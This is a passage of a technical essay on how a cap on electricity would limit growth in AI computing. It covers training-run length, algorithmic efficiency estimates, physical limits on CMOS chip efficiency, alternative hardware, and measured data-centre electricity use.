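If power is fixed and a longer run gives more compute, a developer might be expected to train for several years. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, explain why this would be a mistake. Imagine a developer with a fixed budget who wants the best possible model by a certain date. Waiting before buying the chips gets more computing per dollar but leaves less time to use it. If the run lasts *L* years and hardware improves at a continuous rate *g*, the compute by the deadline is proportional to

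**e⁻ᵍᴸ × L**

because starting *L* years earlier means buying hardware that is worse by a factor of eᵍᴸ. This is largest when *L* = 1/*g*. A longer run would lose to one that started later.

With computing per dollar improving at a rate of 0.281 a year, the best length for a training run is 1 ÷ 0.281, or 3.6 years. But developers usually fix the training method at the start of a run too, so they miss later improvements in algorithms. Sevilla and colleagues assumed that algorithms improve at a rate of 0.541 a year, which shortens the best length to 1 ÷ (0.281 + 0.541), or 1.2 years, and gives the limit of 14 to 15 months.

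The 0.541 figure came from image-recognition models, and algorithms for language models seem to have improved faster. Epoch AI redid the calculation with a threefold gain a year from algorithms and 35% a year from hardware, and got a limit of 8.6 months on training time, with an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Training times for leading language models have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and at that rate would reach this limit around May 2027. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Once runs stop getting longer, developers could make up for the lost growth by adding chips faster, but a power cap would make that difficult.

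Under a cap on power, energy is the scarce resource instead of money, so the relevant hardware rate is the growth in operations per joule. This change barely affects the best length for a training run, which is 8.4 months if operations per joule grow 40% a year and algorithms still improve threefold. The assumed rate of algorithmic improvement has a much larger effect. The best length is about 15 months if algorithms improve 1.6-fold a year and four and a half months if they improve tenfold.

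In a LessWrong forum discussion of *The longest training run*, a reader asked why companies would not move a half-trained model to newer chips. In 2026, Sevilla and colleagues added an analysis of a developer who keeps buying new chips during the run with a growing budget. Keeping the same training method throughout the run is still a disadvantage, and the best length is 10.2 months. The reader also pointed out that companies have strong reasons to build on models they have already trained. To the extent that they do, compute accumulates from one run to the next and the limit on a single run matters less.

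### Algorithmic efficiency

The results developers get from a given number of operations depend on algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little compute a method needs to reach a given level of performance. If a new method needs a third of the compute, the effect is the same as having a larger fleet of chips, as *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes. Researchers multiply the number of operations by algorithmic efficiency to get "effective compute".

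For language models, the usual starting point is a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that algorithmic efficiency improves about threefold a year. If the energy efficiency of chips also improves 40% a year, effective compute would grow 1.4 × 3 = 4.2-fold a year under a power cap. The raw compute of the largest training runs happens to grow at the same rate today, so without a cap their effective compute grows about 4.2 × 3 = 12.6-fold a year. On these figures, capability would keep rising under a cap, but clearly more slowly than now.

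More recent estimates range widely. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) collects them and gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds around ninefold among the models with the best algorithms at each date, with estimates from 3 to 40. The highest figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which measures how quickly the minimum compute needed to reach each of several capability levels has fallen.

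Catching up to existing AI capabilities is easier than advancing the frontier, which matters if power is capped. Developers can use distillation, which trains a small model on the output of a large one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its parent model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the parent. Distillation can therefore reproduce existing capabilities with much less compute, but someone has to train the large model first.

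Threefold may also be too high. The 2024 estimate assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any one time. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that dropping this assumption could reduce the estimated growth rate to as little as one-ninth. In Epoch AI's post, one of the researchers behind the original estimate calls this potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal".

Direct experiments have also given lower figures, though only for very small models. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained models with the published methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, about a ten-millionth of a leading training run. Efficiency improved 1.57-fold a year. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* reports 1.61-fold a year from the training contest, where the data stay the same. Both leave out most of the later stages of training,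 such as teaching a model to reason step by step, which have produced much recent progress.

For inference, *The Price of Progress* (2025) measured how fast the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell among openly available models. After removing the part due to cheaper hardware, it found a fall of about threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares this with two other estimates of three- to fourfold. One of those is for training compute and the other is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, so the agreement among the three is weaker evidence than it seems.

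Over five years under a power cap, with chips improving 40% a year, effective compute would grow 56-fold if algorithms improve 1.6-fold a year, 1,300-fold at threefold and more than 500,000-fold at tenfold. Estimates of chip improvement differ much less, implying that compute would grow 3-fold or 9-fold. A good measurement of algorithmic progress would therefore be much more useful for predicting how a power cap would affect AI's capabilities than a better estimate of Koomey's law.

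Large increases in compute reduce a model's errors only modestly. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) uses an exponent of 0.063 for the relation between compute and excess loss, the part of a model's prediction error that more compute can remove. At that exponent, using 5.4 times as much compute lowers the excess loss by 10%, and using 1,300 times as much lowers it by 36%.

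Some researchers think AI could speed up its own development so much that progress accelerates even with no new chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models this case, in which automated researchers have to become more efficient fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Tadepalli pools four estimates of algorithmic progress into a rate of about 2.5-fold a year. This puts the outcome almost exactly on the threshold, with progress accelerating in 49% of the simulations. The model counts the compute that runs the AI researchers but leaves out the compute they would need for experiments and for training new models, which a power cap would also restrict.

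### Algorithms that need more compute to pay off

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) give evidence in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that algorithms and compute are linked. The arithmetic so far has treated them as independent, so that a cap on one would not affect the other. Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern language model, removed recent improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements each reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, including the change of basic design, they reduced it by a factor of 7.9, whereas multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7.

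Gundlach and colleagues then varied the amount of compute. After 2017, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, replaced an older design called the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly easy level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They extrapolate that the transformer's advantage grows to 352-fold at the compute used by leading models in 2023. A better balance between model size and training data adds a factor of 3.7, which also grows with scale. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the efficiency gains they reconstruct for 2012 to 2023. All the gains together come to about 2.1-fold a year.

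On this account, much of the apparent progress from new ideas came from a couple of old ideas whose benefits increased as training runs grew. The measured rate of progress therefore depends on the baseline. Models that use only part of their network for each token need about half the compute of an ordinary transformer at any scale. Successively larger models of this type seem to get 63% more efficient every year when compared with an LSTM, but show no improvement when compared with an ordinary transformer. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including energy limits, could substantially slow algorithmic progress.

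Epoch AI points out that the conclusions extrapolate from LSTM experiments below 10¹⁷ FLOP to about 10²³ FLOP. It also notes that models improved considerably in the year before its post with little growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation. Patel and Han's results support this, since they found that between 2019 and 2025 better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 and changes to the models reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Better data might keep helping under a cap. But most of the datasets they tested were selected from the same collection of web pages, which developers can filter only a limited number of times, and Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering helps large models less.

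Finding new algorithms takes power too. Some methods look good in small trials and fail in large ones, or the reverse, so developers have to test them at scale. Epoch AI estimates that training, experiments and inference each use about a third of AI's power. If total power were capped, running more experiments would mean training smaller models or giving users fewer answers. I expect algorithms would still improve, but assuming they would improve at the full historical rate seems too optimistic.

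### In what sense Koomey's law is a bound

The formula for computing growth under a power cap is simple arithmetic, but the growth rate in it must be estimated from data. Koomey's law provides that rate by extending a past trend, which has already slowed once. The resulting limit on AI's growth is therefore a projection. A new type of chip could push growth above it, and a slowdown in chipmaking could keep growth below it.

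The calculation is still informative as a projection, because even generous assumptions leave a large gap. If chips improved 40% a year, owners replaced the whole fleet every year, and utilisation and PUE went from the bottom of their present ranges to perfection, total AI compute would grow about 29-fold in five years. That is less than half of the 64-fold growth it would reach on its present course.

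## The physics: how far efficiency can still rise

If power is capped, AI computing can keep growing only while operations per joule keep rising. Thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for erasing information, and today's chips use thousands of times that minimum or more. The transistors and wires in these chips could never get close to it. The most detailed estimate puts their limit at about 200 times the efficiency of the leading chips of 2023.

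### The Landauer limit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing information must release heat. Take a memory cell that is equally likely to hold a 0 or a 1. Resetting it to 0 turns two possible states into one, which lowers the cell's entropy by *k* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much. At a temperature of 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, the heat released is at least

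***kT* ln 2 = 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 = 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules**

Ordinary logic erases information constantly. An AND gate turns two bits into one, and when the output is 0, three different inputs could have produced it.

Estimates of how far chips are from the Landauer limit vary widely. *A path toward ultra-low-energy computing* (DeBenedictis, Frank and colleagues, 2016) puts computers at 100 to 10,000 times *kT* per operation. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) gives 1,000 to a million times the Landauer limit for each switch of a logic gate. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (2026) gives about 100,000 times, and notes that the limit holds only for an idealised, very slow process.

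A chip that switched at the Landauer limit would also be useless, because heat makes electrons jostle at random, which can flip a bit. If an energy barrier *E* holds the bit in place, the chance of a flip is roughly e^(−*E*/*kT*). That chance is one half for a barrier of *kT* ln 2, about one in a thousand for a barrier ten times as high, and about one in 10³⁰ for one 100 times as high. An H100 has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.83 billion cycles a second. If a tenth of them switch in each cycle, the chip makes 1.5 × 10¹⁹ switches a second. At ten times the limit, it would make about 10¹⁶ errors a second, and at 100 times, one error every few thousand years. Reliable switching therefore needs 10 to 100 times as much energy as the Landauer limit.

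### A limit for today's kind of chip

Nearly all digital chips use a technology called CMOS (complementary metal-oxide-semiconductor). Their transistors represent bits as electric charge, and most of the energy in that charge turns into heat when they switch. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how many operations per joule such chips could ever reach. They chose 4-bit operations to get an optimistic bound, and added the energy that switches the transistors to the energy that charges the wires between them:

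**energy per operation = *N* × *Q* + *N* × *C* × *L* × *V*²**

They gave each quantity a range for the best chip that engineers might eventually build.

| Quantity | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| *Q*, energy per transistor switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ J | 10⁻¹⁸ J |
| *N*, switches per operation, each charging one wire | 30 | 3,000 |
| *C*, wire capacitance per metre | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ F | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ F |
| *L*, wire length per switch | 12.5 nm | 190 nm |
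| *V*, supply voltage | 0.1 V | 0.6 V |

The energy per switch runs from about 10 to 350 times the Landauer limit, in line with the need for reliability. (The paper prints the limit as 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which is *kT* without the ln 2, but the range is wide enough for this not to matter.)

Ho and colleagues estimated the number of switches from a published circuit that multiplies two 4-bit integers. Its 16 AND gates and 12 adders need 368 transistors, which they reduced to 300 by assuming that a designer could merge some parts. Their low figure is 30, because typically only about 10% of transistors switch in a given cycle. Their high figure is 3,000, which assumes that all 300 switch and that control circuits and other overheads multiply the number by ten. The H100 has a similar overhead. It has 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it completes per cycle, and Ho and colleagues attribute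 at least a third of these, or about 49,000, to 16-bit arithmetic. A bare 16-bit multiplier needs only about 4,800.

The high figure for wire capacitance is today's value, which hardly changed between 2007 and 2022. Thinner wires have more resistance, which slows the signals, and the insulators that would reduce capacitance are often too brittle to survive manufacturing. Wire length depends on how closely engineers can pack transistors. Current chips have about 240 nanometres of wire per transistor, five times the spacing between neighbouring gates. In its roadmap, the industry expects that spacing to shrink only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037, while the low figure is based on a spacing of 2.5 nanometres.

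Voltage matters most because the energy needed to charge a wire rises with the square of the voltage. Chips now run at about 0.7 volts. In theory a transistor can switch at 0.036 volts, but studies of real circuits found that energy use is lowest at around 0.2 volts. Below that, leakage wastes more energy than the lower voltage saves.

Ho and colleagues checked the size of leakage and left it out of the final sum. Transistors with a raised, fin-shaped channel have cut leakage by orders of magnitude since the early 2000s. They calculate that even with no further improvement, leakage would use a tenth to a hundredth as much power as switching in a typical case near the limit.

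They then drew values at random from all the ranges, many thousands of times, and calculated the efficiency for each draw. The geometric mean is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, or 0.2 femtojoules (fJ, 10⁻¹⁵ joules) per operation. The standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of five in either direction. The researchers chose the ranges by judgement and call the result a first-pass attempt. They counted mainly the short wires inside the arithmetic circuits, so a chip that has to fetch its data from memory would fall short of the limit.

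### Why wires use so much of the energy

Shrinking a transistor reduces the energy it needs to switch, roughly with the square of its dimensions. But a wire's capacitance per metre stays about the same as chips' features shrink, and the total length of wire, which is kilometres in a modern chip, keeps growing. A 2004 study of a microprocessor found that wires accounted for about half of its switching energy, and Ho and colleagues think they have probably come to account for most of it since.

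Moving data across a chip or reading it from main memory takes much more energy than doing arithmetic on it. Ho and colleagues list about 150 fJ for a 16-bit operation on current chips, 600 fJ for sending a single bit across the chip and around 5,000 fJ for reading a bit from main memory. Moving one 16-bit number across the chip therefore takes about 64 times as much energy as doing arithmetic on it. Designers save energy by using each number many times once it arrives, which is one reason AI chips do so well at multiplying large matrices.

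At the limit, the balance would be more even. In the middle of Ho and colleagues' ranges, the transistors and the short wires each use about 0.05 fJ per operation. But the wires' range is much wider, and at the unfavourable end they use 14 times as much as the transistors. The ranges for wires alone multiply out to between 2.4 × 10¹³ and 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. (The paper's summary gives an upper end of 1.3 × 10¹⁸, apparently a misprint, since its discussion of leakage uses 10¹⁹.)

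### How many years of improvement remain

The H100 does 1.4 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule. To compare this with a limit for 4-bit numbers, Ho and colleagues assumed that energy grows with the square of a number's length, so a 16-bit operation needs 16 times the energy of a 4-bit one. Their central estimate of the limit is then 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule, 207 times the H100's efficiency. One standard deviation either way gives a range of roughly 40 to 1,000 times the H100's efficiency.

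| Yearly improvement | Years from 2023 to a 207-fold gain | One standard deviation either way |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 16 | 11–21 |
| 31% (doubling every 2.6 years) | 20 | 14–26 |
| 26% | 23 | 16–30 |

Three years of efficiency growth at 40% a year would already have used up a factor of 2.7 of the room for improvement. The actual figure depends on the number format, as a comparison with NVIDIA's Rubin shows. The table gives efficiency in trillions of operations per joule for both of Rubin's reported power ratings, 1,800 and 2,300 watts.

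| Format | Estimated limit | Rubin | Remaining gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 290 | 1.7–2.2 | 130- to 170-fold |
| 8-bit | 1,200 | 7.6–9.7 | 120- to 155-fold |
| 4-bit | 4,700 | 15–19 | 240- to 310-fold |

The 4-bit row is the fairest comparison, because Ho and colleagues derived the limit for that format. Rubin's 4-bit arithmetic is less than nine times as fast as its 16-bit arithmetic, whereas it would be 16 times as fast under the square rule. Much of the chip's energy evidently goes to work such as moving data, which does not shrink with the square of the number's length. Across the three formats, the remaining gain would take 14 to 17 more years at 40% a year, or 21 to 25 years at 26%.

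These dates assume that efficiency rises at a steady rate until it reaches the limit. Progress would probably slow well before that point, as each further gain became harder.

### Is the floor 100 femtojoules?

Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala (2026) give a much less hopeful figure in *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence*. They write that estimates of the CMOS floor are typically around 100 fJ per operation, and that the best systems are approaching it. Their figure is about 500 times the 0.2 fJ implied by Ho and colleagues, whom they cite as one of two sources. If 100 fJ were the floor for 8-bit arithmetic, AI chips would have almost no room left to improve, since Rubin uses between 103 and 131 fJ.

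Precision explains only part of the difference. If energy per operation scales with the square of the number of bits, Ho and colleagues' central estimate is 0.9 fJ for an 8-bit operation, 3.4 fJ for a 16-bit one and 14 fJ for a 32-bit one, all far below 100 fJ. Their paper does mention 100 fJ, but as the upper end of the energy needed to switch one logic gate in present-day chips.

The other source is a 2019 article by Matthew Marinella and Sapan Agarwal of Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre. Its chart plots the energy per "useful computation" from ENIAC onwards. The 2022 slides *Energy Efficient Deep Neural Network Processing*, by Marinella, Xiao and colleagues, show an adapted version in which the label reads "Digital CMOS Limits?". Marinella's 2019 slides, *Neuromorphic Computing with Analog Nonvolatile Memory*, explain that such figures include the energy for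 moving data and everything else the chip does. Dividing the power of a whole phone processor by its 8-bit operations per second gives 500 to 1,000 fJ per operation. Neither set of slides derives a limit from physics.

Chips on sale already use less than 100 fJ per operation. Rubin uses 51 to 66 fJ for a 4-bit operation. NVIDIA's specification for a 100 MW site works out to 71 fJ including cooling and networks, though the chips there are unlikely to all reach peak speed at once. Katti and colleagues' own table includes a digital CMOS chip, Intel's Loihi 2, at 15 trillion operations per joule, or 67 fJ per operation. The 100 fJ figure is best read as a rough guess at where efficiency gains might start to get harder for whole chips doing 8-bit arithmetic. The 0.2 fJ figure is an estimate for 4-bit arithmetic alone under ideal design. The practical limit for a complete AI chip probably lies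 between them, but nobody seems to have calculated it as carefully as the 0.2 fJ figure.

### Physics or ingenuity

In 1985 the physicist Richard Feynman estimated that computers could become 100 billion (10¹¹) times more efficient than they were then, based on the energy needed to switch a transistor made of three atoms. Koomey and colleagues found that efficiency had risen by a factor of 40,000 by 2009, leaving room for a further factor of 2.5 million. Koomey told MIT Technology Review that progress is "only limited by our cleverness, not the physics".

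Koomey was more cautious in Slashdot's *Jonathan Koomey Answers Your Questions*, also from 2011. A reader had calculated that doubling efficiency every 18 months would exhaust Feynman's margin in 2043. Koomey agreed with the arithmetic and expected current methods to hit some kind of limit by then, probably earlier. At the slower rate since 2000, the margin would run out in about 2066.

Zhang (2022), in *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!*, and Bashir, Irwin and colleagues (2022), in *Sustainable Computing*, also extend the pre-2000 rate, and calculate that computers would reach the Landauer limit in 2050. Zhang thinks the rate of improvement is falling, which would make the date later. Bashir and colleagues add that nobody yet knows how close CMOS circuits can get to the limit. Ho and colleagues estimate that CMOS cannot get very close. If a 4-bit operation erased only 30 bits,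 the Landauer limit would allow 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, about 2,500 times Ho and colleagues' central figure for CMOS.

Koomey's view holds up well for the next decade or so, because known engineering plans fall far short of what physics allows. The industry's roadmap projects that gate spacing will shrink to 38 nanometres and voltage will fall to 0.6 volts by 2037, which would cut the energy for charging each wire by a factor of only 1.7. Reaching the middle of Ho and colleagues' ranges would take about an eightfold saving from lower voltage, a fivefold saving from shorter wires and a threefold saving from lower capacitance. Physics permits all of these, but the roadmap doesn't show how to achieve them. More specialised circuits and better use of data can also improve efficiency, as they have recently.

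Electricity has also cost so little compared with the chips that designers have had little reason to prioritize energy efficiency. A power cap would change that. Owners might run chips more slowly at a lower voltage and buy more of them, which would raise operations per joule without new inventions.

### Analogue and neuromorphic chips

The CMOS estimate does not cover hardware that works on other principles, such as analogue in-memory computing, which saves much of the energy used to move data by doing arithmetic where the data are stored. The chip holds a neural network's weights as electrical conductances in a grid of wires. When a voltage is applied to a row, the current through each cell equals the voltage times the cell's conductance, and the currents add up along each column. The grid therefore multiplies a matrix by a list of numbers in one step.

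Marinella and colleagues modelled such a grid at 12 fJ per 8-bit operation, against 2,718 fJ for a digital equivalent. That digital figure is now out of date, since Rubin uses only about 100 to 130 fJ. Actual analogue chips use much more than the modelled 12 fJ. Katti and colleagues list IBM's research chip HERMES at 2.5 trillion operations per joule in its precise mode and 9.8 trillion in its less precise mode, or about 400 and 100 fJ per operation.

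Accuracy is the other difficulty, because conductances are imprecise and drift. Marinella and colleagues simulated an image-recognition network using measurements of a commercial type of memory cell. The network's accuracy fell from 76.5% to 74.3% when they included the cells' errors, and to 66.6% after five days of drift. Training is even harder because the chip has to constantly change the conductances by exact amounts.

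Newer memory devices may do better, but they are at an early stage. Live in the Future, a technology site, reports that a Cambridge group published a memory device in March 2026 that switches with a millionth of the current of conventional oxide devices. The switching current of one component is a poor guide to the energy of a whole computation, which also includes the energy used by wires and by converting signals between analogue and digital. Katti and colleagues highlight a 2025 array, built from a different device, that stores 2 kilobytes, while a Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes of memory.

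Neuromorphic chips imitate the brain more broadly, placing memory next to small computing units that communicate only through occasional pulses, so inactive parts use little energy. Katti and colleagues rate Loihi 2 at nearly three times the H100's efficiency. Their H100 figure relies on skipping zeros, and in ordinary arithmetic Loihi 2 is about five times as efficient. Rubin has since narrowed that lead to 1.5 to 2 times at 8 bits. Networks that use pulses are also hard to train, and their software is immature. Katti and colleagues expect the chips to suit robots and sensors long before data centres.

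By one projection, neuromorphic and analogue designs could plausibly improve efficiency 10- to 100-fold over the next 10 to 20 years, relative to 2020 CMOS chips. If Koomey's law held at its present rate, efficiency would rise about 14-fold in 10 years and 200-fold in 20. These designs may therefore keep the trend going rather than beat it.

### Optical and quantum hardware

Light can carry data without charging a wire, so optical links could reduce the energy needed to send a bit from one chip to another, which is now 1,000 to 10,000 fJ. Computing with light is harder because light beams barely affect one another and are difficult to store. An optical processor still needs electronics for memory and many steps of the calculation, and each conversion between light and electricity uses energy.

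*The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* argues that photonic, neuromorphic and quantum hardware cannot offset growing demand indefinitely. For quantum computers, it cites the energy needed for cooling. Moving one joule of heat from a processor at 0.015 kelvin to a room at 300 kelvin takes at least 20,000 joules of work. Katti and colleagues foresee very large energy savings from quantum computers, but only for narrow classes of problems and not before the second half of the century.

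### Reversible computing

Reversible computing could in principle go below the Landauer limit, because the limit applies only to erased information. A reversible circuit keeps enough information to run each step backwards, so it need not erase anything. It also has to raise and lower its voltages gradually. An ordinary chip connects each wire abruptly to the power supply and later drains it, which turns the stored energy into heat. If the voltage changes gradually, most of the energy can flow back into the supply for reuse, and slower changes lose less.

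Vaire Computing, a London start-up, has built a test chip called Ice River that does both. In May 2025, Fortune reported the company's claim that early tests of its components pointed to a halving of the electricity needed for many computations (Kahn, 2025). Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports that the chip, tested that August, used around 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives an energy-recovery factor of 1.41 for an adding circuit and 1.77 for a simple array of capacitors. If the factor is a conventional circuit's energy use divided by that of Vaire's circuit, 1.41 corresponds to a saving of 29%. The efficiency of leading AI chips improves by that much in about a year.

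Ice River is a first attempt, and Vaire's co-founder Hannah Earley told eeNews Europe that the company had deliberately kept the chip's logic simple and unoptimised. FirstPrinciples, a science magazine, cites theoretical estimates that reversible chips could be up to 4,000 times as efficient as ordinary ones. It says Vaire wants a commercially competitive chip by 2027 or 2028.

The main objection to reversible computing is that it is slow. Koomey joked to Slashdot's readers that it offers near-infinite efficiency only to people who can wait infinitely long for an answer. Ice River handles data at 500 megahertz, a little over a quarter of the H100's clock speed, so it would need several times as many circuits to match an ordinary chip's output. Aatmesh Shrivastava, a computer engineer at Northeastern University, told Science News that cooler chips allow denser packing, which can make up for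 the lost speed but raises the cost. Erik DeBenedictis, who runs the computing company Zettaflops, considers Vaire much closer to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it. He has published on low-energy computing with Michael Frank, now a scientist at Vaire, so his opinion is not entirely independent.

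## Measurements: how much electricity data centres and AI tasks use

Between 2010 and 2018, the number of applications hosted in data centres grew 6.5-fold, while the centres' electricity use rose only 6%. Better chips contributed, as did changes in how fully companies used their servers and where they put them. Some of those changes cannot be repeated, and electricity use has risen steeply since 2018.

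### The plateau of the 2010s

The figures come from *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues, 2020). Nobody compiled official statistics on the electricity use of the world's data centres, so the researchers built a bottom-up model. They estimated how many servers, storage drives and network devices were in operation, multiplied the number of each by its typical energy use, and added the energy for cooling. Earlier studies had scaled up an old total in line with internet traffic or investment, and some concluded that energy use had doubled since 2010. *How much energy do data centers really use?* (Masanet and Lei, 2020) explains that such extrapolations capture the growth in demand but miss most of the gains in efficiency.

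*Our article on changes in data center electricity use* (Koomey, 2020) lists the main changes. A compute instance is a virtual machine, which is software that imitates a computer and typically runs one application.

| Quantity | Change from 2010 to 2018 |
|---|---|
| Electricity use | 194 to 205 TWh (up 6%) |
| Compute instances | 6.5-fold rise |
| Data-centre internet traffic | 11-fold rise |
| Storage capacity | 26-fold rise |
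| Physical servers | up 30% |
| Energy a server needs for a given amount of computing | fell by a factor of 4 |
| Energy per terabyte of storage | fell by a factor of almost 10 |
| Average PUE | fell 25% |

Electricity use per compute instance fell by a factor of about 6.1. Based on the table, each physical server hosted five times as many instances (6.5 ÷ 1.3), and the lower PUE cut electricity use per instance by a further factor of 1.33. Together these changes would have cut it by a factor of about 6.7, so the average server, with its share of storage and networking, must have drawn about 9% more power than before.

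The fivefold gain combines better chips with fuller use of servers. By 2018 a server could do about four times as much computing for the same energy. Virtualisation, software that lets many applications share one machine, put that capacity to use. Multiplying the fourfold gain by the fivefold one would count much of the same improvement twice.

The fall in PUE came largely from a move to bigger data centres. According to the industry news site Data Center Knowledge, small traditional data centres ran 79% of compute instances in 2010. By 2018, large cloud data centres with much better cooling ran 89%.

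### Which of these savings AI can repeat

Chips are still becoming more energy-efficient, by roughly 26% to 40% a year. Moving to more efficient buildings would save AI little electricity, because AI sites already average a PUE of about 1.145. Smith and colleagues put the average for all US data centres at 1.45 in 2024, down from 1.55 in 2018. If every site matched the AI average, the same computing would take about a fifth less electricity, a one-time saving.

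On Smith and colleagues' assumptions, doubling the activity of inference servers from 20% to 40% of full computing intensity would cut the energy per answer by about 28%. The extra work would have to be tasks that can wait for quiet hours, when the servers would otherwise be idle.

The plateau also depended on modest growth in demand. Compute instances increased by about 26% a year, but a 20% annual fall in energy per instance almost cancelled that growth. AI's total computing has been growing about 2.3-fold a year. If data centres' computing had grown that fast in the 2010s, their electricity use would have risen by more than 80% a year, even with the same energy savings per instance. Instances are an imperfect measure of computing because one in 2018 probably did more than one in 2010, so the real gain in efficiency may have been larger.

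Data centres also had enough power in those years. The period shows how much computing an industry can add through efficiency when demand grows slowly, but it is poor evidence of what companies would do if they wanted far more power than they could get.

Even the size of the plateau is disputed. *How much energy do data centers use?*, by a co-author of a review of 258 such estimates, reports 2020 estimates of 196 TWh from Masanet's group and 400 TWh from a group represented by Hintemann. It describes these as the only credible global models. US estimates support a plateau, but several of the same researchers worked on them.

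### The rise since 2018

The *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, written by Shehabi, Smith and colleagues (2024) for Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a government research centre, traced the electricity consumption of US data centres. A later report by Smith and colleagues from the same laboratory adds figures for 2024.

| Year | US data-centre electricity | Share of US electricity |
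|---|---|---|
| 2014–2016 | about 60 TWh a year | – |
| 2018 | 76 TWh | 1.9% |
| 2023 | 176 TWh | 4.4% |
| 2024 | 192 TWh | 4.7% |

Data centres' electricity use more than doubled between 2018 and 2023, growing 18% a year. Smith and colleagues put growth from 2023 to 2024 at 14%, rather than the 9% the table implies, because they revised the earlier years down. That implies a revised 2023 figure of about 168 TWh. They made the revision mainly because reported GPU shipments were lower and they had changed their assumptions about how hard inference servers work. These totals, like those for the 2010s, are modelled from sales data, and neither laboratory report had much metered electricity use to check them against.

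Smith and colleagues attribute the growth in energy use to both AI servers and conventional ones. The number of servers in US data centres grew from 16.3 million in 2018 to 30.9 million in 2024, of which 4.2 million had GPUs or other AI chips. The other 26.7 million alone were 64% more than the 2018 total. The world's stock of servers had grown 30% during the whole of the previous plateau. Each AI server draws much more power than a conventional one, so AI servers make up a larger share of energy use than of the server count.

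Data centres' electricity use is also accelerating worldwide. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental organisation that compiles energy statistics, estimates that data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, 17% more than the year before. Consumption by AI-focused data centres rose 50%. The world's total electricity demand grew 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*.

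### AI's share of the capacity

Epoch AI estimates that all AI data centres had a power capacity of about 30 GW in the last quarter of 2025, close to the peak demand of New York State. ICTbusiness' *Data Center Electricity Consumption Set to Grow 26 Percent in 2026* cites an estimate by the consultancy Gartner of 104 GW for data centres of every kind in 2025. Gartner's figure also appears to be capacity, because the IEA's 485 TWh averages only 55 GW over a year. On these estimates, AI had a little under 30% of the world's data-centre capacity. Its share of the electricity would be similar if AI sites used the same fraction of their capacity as other sites, and higher if they used a larger fraction.

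Ostrovsky says only that AI drew "tens of gigawatts" in mid-2026. If capacity kept growing at EPRI's estimate of 64% a year, it would now be close to 50 GW.

Individual sites have grown faster than the total. Since mid-2024, the record for the largest AI data centre, by the power of its computing equipment, has doubled every ten months, or 2.3-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the three largest in November:

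| Site | Power capacity of computing equipment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,037 MW |
| Colossus 2 | 946 MW |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 824 MW |

For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. The figures in the table exclude cooling. They are also capacities, so actual use may be lower. Where Epoch AI knows the number and type of chips, it multiplies the number by the server power per chip. Otherwise, it often estimates power from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images. It expects about 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the ranking of these three sites is uncertain.

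According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months, or grown about 3.3-fold a year, faster than the 2.3-fold growth in power. Computing per watt has therefore risen about 43% a year, close to the 40% trend for leading AI chips. Both records cover little more than two years and depend partly on the chips' specifications, so the match is a consistency check, not a new measurement of efficiency. The figures suggest that most of the growth in computing capacity at the largest sites has come from adding power.

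### The energy of a chatbot prompt

Google reported in 2025 that a median text prompt to its Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh), 33 times less than a year earlier. The figure covers the AI chips, the ordinary processors and memory that support them, idle machines kept in reserve, and overheads such as cooling. It excludes the energy used to train the model.

Chips that improve 40% a year would explain a factor of only 1.4 in the 33-fold fall, even if Google had replaced all its chips that year. The remaining factor of about 24 must have come from changes such as smaller models, better software and busier servers. A median can also fall because users start sending different prompts or the company switches most of them to a cheaper model. The 33-fold fall is therefore a poor guide to how much more computing the same power could support.

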